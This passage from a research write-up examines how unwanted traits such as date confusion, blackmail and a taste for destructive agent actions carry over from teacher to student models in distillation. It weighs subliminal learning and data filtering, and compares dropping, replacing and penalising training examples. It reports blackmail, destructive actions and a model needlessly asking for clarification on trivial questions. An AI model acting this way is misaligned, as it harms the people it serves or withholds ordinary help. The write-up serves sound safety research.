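The companion post considers seven hypotheses, and the teacher swaps are evidence against several of them. The students' pretraining can't have made date confusion and blackmail inevitable, since training on other teachers' answers removed both. A single "Gemini" character probably doesn't produce all three traits either, because negative emotion responded differently to the swaps than the other two did.

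Another hypothesis is subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data such as lists of numbers. One objection is that the original experiments found this only when both models shared the same base, which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash do not. Newer work cited in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) weakens this objection, because traits passed between model families through ordinary instruction data, even when the data was fully paraphrased.

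Two explanations remain plausible for date confusion and blackmail. The filter may miss mild versions of the trait, which then grow into the obvious version, or the remaining answers may still point to a character who has the trait. If each of 1,000 demonstrations is 1 per cent more likely to come from a character who doubts dates than from one who doesn't, together they favour the doubter by 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000 to one. Dropping 70 of them still leaves odds of about 10,000 to one. But replacing those 70 with answers that are each 20 per cent less likely to come from the doubter makes the odds nearly 600 to one against the doubter. Google DeepMind says it can't tell which explanation is right.

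*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found the same difficulty with agents that prefer destructive actions. After a keyword filter had cleaned the data, a language model checked all 1,200 remaining examples and removed only one. The trait's transfer to students then averaged 41.8 per cent over three runs, compared with 35.5 per cent before. The increase means little because results varied widely between runs, but the extra check clearly did not stop the transfer.

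### Omitting, replacing and penalising

Deleting a demonstration of a behaviour stops it from training the model towards that behaviour, but doesn't train the model away from it. Suppose a model asked to summarise a document from 2026 accepts the date with probability 0.4, doubts it with probability 0.4 and refuses the task with probability 0.2. The table shows one training step of size 1 on this prompt, ignoring the effects of other data.

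| Response | Before | Prompt dropped | Doubt marked as bad | Acceptance demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the date | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Doubts the date | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Refuses | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Dropping the prompt does not itself change the model's behaviour, but the other demonstrations may still push the model towards doubt. Marking the doubting answer as bad lowers its probability slightly more than demonstrating acceptance does, but it also makes a refusal more likely.

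The swaps that worked in Google's experiments correspond to the last column. They replaced one demonstration with another and never penalised an answer, so they are evidence that better demonstrations help, but not that negative examples do. Penalties would also depend on finding the bad answers, and a developer who chooses negative examples with a filter that misses mild cases of a trait will miss those cases too.

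Google DeepMind tried adding worse answers when it taught Gemini 3 Flash good traits. For each prompt, it generated a second answer without the trait and trained on the pair. Ordinary DPO mainly made the rejected answers extremely unlikely instead of making the good ones more likely. A bounded version of DPO sometimes did marginally better than SFT, but it was harder to keep stable, and Google DeepMind concluded that it wasn't worth using. The test only covered adding good traits, and penalising worse answers might work better for removing a specific bad trait.

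In the same project, good demonstrations failed to teach the model when not to ask for clarification. The team wanted it to ask when a request was vague, and every example they wrote was reasonable. But the trained model asked all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Either a negative example or a demonstration that simply answers "2" could have corrected this.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) comes closer to comparing deletion with other ways of removing a trait. Its researchers planted unwanted traits in SFT and DPO data, then tried to train models on that data without the models learning the traits. For broad, diffuse traits, deleting the affected tokens was less reliable than changing the reward, steering the model's internal state during training, or adding prompts that asked for the trait. A developer may not know which traits to look for, as these researchers did.
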